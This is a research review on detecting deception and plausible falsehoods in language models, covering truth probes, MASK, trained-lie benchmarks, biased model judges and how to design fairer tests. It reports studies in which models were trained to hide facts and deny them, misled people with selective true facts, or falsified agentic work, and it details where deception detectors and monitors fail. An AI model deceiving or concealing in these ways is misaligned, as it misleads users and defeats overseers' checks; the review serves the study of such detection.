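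This comparison works as well on plausible lies as on implausible ones. Most readers don't know the US poverty rate in 2020 and would accept a wide range of figures, but a model that gives 11.4% when asked neutrally and a different figure in a press release has contradicted itself. But if the model gives the same wrong figure both times, MASK counts it as honest, so the method misses plausible falsehoods that are sincere errors. Someone also has to identify the relevant fact and write a neutral question about it, so the method suits testing models better than filtering their everyday answers.

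Even the lies that MASK finds are open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines a MASK example in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short piece of fiction that included a description of the agent's rigid posture. MASK would count the agent's false assurance as dishonest, although an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the newer and larger ones mostly answered no.

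### Reading the model's internal activations

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before choosing each word. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe might detect even a lie that sounds plausible, because it doesn't depend on the wording.

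In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others trained a probe of this kind on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary answers would trigger a false alarm, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual pieces of text rather than the average score of each answer. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

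Establishing what a probe has learned to recognise is much harder than fixing a mistaken threshold. If the true statements in its training set are also the likely ones, a probe that detects likelihood will score as well as one that detects truth, but it will then classify plausible falsehoods as true.

### Truth or likelihood?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that some early probes had not learned to detect truth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell for the model LLaMA 30B and trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. It classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer it read. When they added "not" to such statements, its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated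 statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better training data can't completely solve the problem. Researchers have to label each statement as true or false, so they choose statements that nobody disputes. In such a set, the true statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and alike in many other ways. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead of truth would still score almost perfectly. If it had learned common belief, for example, it would fail only on claims where common belief differs from the truth, and a plausible falsehood is often such a claim.

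Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their tests to separate truth from likelihood. They used simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and their negations. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated statements about cities and −0.89 across those about Spanish translations. A probe that detected only likelihood would get most of these negated statements wrong.

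They also trained a probe on likelihood, using text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a very probable word or a less probable one. It worked well on ordinary Spanish translations, where truth and probability go together, but did worse than guessing on sets where they conflict. Probes trained instead on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording alone could explain that success. A classifier given only the words scored 0.49 on the same test, compared with 0.97 for the probes.

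This is good evidence that models carry some information about truth beyond the likelihood of the text, but not that every probe finds it. *How High Is 0.6?* also reports that probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones were 55% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter model and 7% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter one. A probe that is wrong 93% of the time has learned a consistent pattern, probably whether the first number is bigger rather than whether the statement is true.

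A probe might also find information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Reversing his advice would give excellent forecasts, but they wouldn't be what he believes. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by shifting the model's activations along the direction their probe had found, to see whether the model would then label false statements as true. It often did, but shifting activations along the likelihood direction also had a considerable effect, which they could not explain.

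Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed", because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models could confuse the two. It describes a very small model trained on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, and later began to separate true from false because doing so helped it predict what came next. If large models learn truth in this way, they could group a misconception with true statements when it often appears in otherwise accurate text.

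### Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

The clearest evidence about plausible errors comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which divides a model's errors by whether the model relied on something it had learned about the subject. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied with "Chicago", and then wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. The researchers call this error an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

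To tell associated hallucinations from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated ones.

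Detectors scored AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors, but 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. When they trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

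An overall score would hide most of this. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones would score 0.85 on all the errors together, because only 16% were associated. The mix depends on what people ask about. Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects but nearly 30% on the most popular, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. A test full of obscure names would therefore overstate how well the detector works for people asking about famous ones.

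The researchers' method of sorting errors partly guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers, since both involve heavy reliance on the subject's name. But measurements they did not use for sorting, such as the strength of the activations for the name, showed the same resemblance. Both models in the study were small, so larger models might separate associated errors from correct answers better.

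An error can seem plausible to a reader even if the model has no strong associations for it. Somebody who has never heard of Brenda Johnston has no reason to doubt that she was born in Portland, but the detectors were good at catching errors of this kind. They struggled with the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, which a reader who knows his life story would reject at once. Probes and people miss different errors, which is a good reason to use both. The most dangerous errors are misconceptions that the model and its readers share, because both may miss them.

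Later research is somewhat encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes could identify politically motivated falsehoods from models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions. These falsehoods are fluent and resemble much published text, so a probe that tracked only likelihood would probably miss them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used false statements that people of an earlier period believed. The direction in the activations that separated these beliefs from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. The paper still warns that its truth probe may respond to coherence or likelihood.

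### Which examples are really lies?

Testing whether a probe detects deception rather than error requires examples in which the model is definitely deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a fixed response, without representing what Alice will believe. A model that plays a liar may be writing fiction. A prompt may also change what the model represents as true, in which case its false answer isn't deceptive.

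The last of these possibilities depends on plausibility. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they used the more far-fetched MASK characters, a simple request to stop role-playing was nearly always enough. They suggest that models may be more likely to accept a prompt as fact when it is plausible. If so, a test built from plausible scenarios will contain more honest mistakes labelled as lies, and a probe that correctly doesn't flag them will seem to have failed.

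Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and others, 2025) has this kind of difficulty. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), it labels a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it would otherwise have got right. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. However, in a setting where models face pressure to avoid helping with weapons, their checks contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of lies and pass only 87% of honest answers.

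Cooney and colleagues tried to produce lies with better evidence that the model believed its statement was false. They trained 13 models to hide something, and kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden fact. One model learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. That denial is plausible because most chatbots could truthfully give it.

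The table compares these trained lies with lies that researchers asked for in a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on request | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

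Part of the fall comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary text and no longer separated the trained lies from honest answers. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still usually ranked those lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had given it an unfair advantage by selecting examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

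Instructions can also make a probe's readings hard to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model always complies with its instructions in the training data, the truth and the instructed answer predict the labels equally well, so a probe can't separate them. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answer, then held the probe fixed while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept, so it may have measured commitment to an answer rather than the answer's truth.

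A model can also deceive people without stating anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models could do so reliably with misleading statements. Such statements are a problem for probes trained to recognise falsehood, and checking each sentence against a source won't expose them either. GPT-4o persuaded people of conspiracy theories using accurate but selective facts.

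### Judges who prefer the better-sounding answer

When no detector gives a clear answer, a person or another model has to judge. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more, even when length has nothing to do with accuracy. Model judges have similar weaknesses. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Wu and Aji in which model judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and praised the style to justify their choice. It also describes a comparison by Chen and others that found weaknesses in both people and models, including deference to authority and a preference for attractive formatting.

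*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives examples of tests for these biases. In one pair, the correct answer states plainly that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The wrong answer claims that the phone will die and cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." In another pair, the wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. Both falsehoods are already plausible to many people, and the citation or confident tone gives a judge another reason to accept them.

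Newer judges still have these biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests in which only an irrelevant feature changed. The typical model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test of deference to authority, three of the five 2026 judges were biased by at least five verdicts per 100, and in another all five were.

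The preference for length varies more between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other judges favoured answers padded with extra text, Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All of them usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, as they should. Anyone using a model as a judge therefore has to test that particular model.

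Letting a judge check the facts helps less than one might expect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database and confirmed that a program had correctly moved all 200 rows. But when the researchers added a false note from an "expert" reviewer, the judge lowered the program's score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the program, despite having seen the evidence that the note was wrong.

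One proposed remedy is structured debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's errors, and a judge who knows less than either model chooses the winner. In principle, a debater could point out that Sokolov's paper doesn't exist, which a judge who saw only one answer might never discover. The low overlap in self-consistent errors between Qwen and Llama suggests that debaters from different developers could often catch each other's mistakes.

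Debate can't help much when both models share a misconception. It also leaves the decision to a judge who may favour the more confident or better-referenced side. A useful test would therefore compare debate with a single adviser on plausible falsehoods specifically. Smith and colleagues mention that debaters could be given a deception detector, but the debate would then have the detector's blind spots.

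### When deceptive answers are rare

If deception is rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false, as with fake video calls. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

Published probes would do worse. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one on records of AI agents that sometimes falsified their work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set for 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The table applies these figures and the corrected figure for Goldowsky-Dill's probe to the same 100,000 answers. The AgentDecept rows are rough because the researchers counted false alarms per conversation turn but detections per complete record.

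| Detector | Deceptive answers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, corrected | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| AgentDecept, 2% false alarms | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| AgentDecept, 1% false alarms | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

In the first row, an alarm still raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to 8.7%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If a second detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 90% of the answers that both flag will be deceptive. If both detectors react to implausible wording, their mistakes are not independent, and the second would add very little.

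A detector that catches 95% of deceptive answers could still miss every plausible one. If 95 of 100 deceptive answers are implausible, the detector could reach that rate by catching all of those and none of the five plausible ones.

### Designing a test that plausibility can't pass

A good test of a detector needs both true statements that sound false and false statements that sound true. The table shows how two imaginary detectors would respond to these statements, one that measures truth and one that measures only likelihood.

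| Statement | Reads truth | Reads likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Passes | Passes |
| An aeroplane's black box is bright orange | Passes | Flags |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | Flags | Passes |
| The earth is a perfect square | Flags | Flags |

With equal numbers of each kind, the likelihood detector gets 50%, the same as guessing. In a more typical test, with 100 plausible true answers and the 100 false answers from the earlier example, it would get 90%.

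Researchers can match the statements by asking people who don't know the answers to rate how likely each one is, then pairing every false statement with a true one of similar rating, much as Bowes and Fazio paired conspiracy theories with trivia. They should also record the probability the model assigns to each statement, because the Obama and Johnston examples show that this probability can differ from a reader's estimate.

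Fluency and source need the same treatment. An editor can rewrite all the answers to a similar length and level of confidence. Researchers can then attach a citation to a random half of the true answers and a random half of the false ones. They need all four combinations to test whether a citation causes a judge's mistake. Pairs like the one about phone charging, in which only the wrong answer has a citation, show that a judge can go wrong, but not whether the citation was the cause.

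*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examined whether probes that seem to detect grammatical sentences actually detect plausible ones. The researchers trained the probes on plausible sentences and tested them on matching sets of plausible and implausible sentences. Accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower on average for the implausible sentences, so the probes were mostly detecting grammar. The same comparison for truth probes would show directly how much they depend on plausibility.

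Researchers should then report the results separately for each level of plausibility, using one threshold fixed in advance. They should also separate honest mistakes from deceptive outputs, since a method such as MASK can find only the deceptive ones. Each group has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If a detector catches half of 20 plausible falsehoods, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, compared with about five if it catches half of 400.

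Separate results for plausible and implausible falsehoods also let users predict how a detector will perform when the mix of errors changes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of implausible falsehoods and 40% of plausible ones. If 80% of a model's errors are implausible, the detector will catch 87% of all its errors. If the developer then releases a model that makes fewer errors, but 80% of them are plausible, the same detector will catch only 52%.
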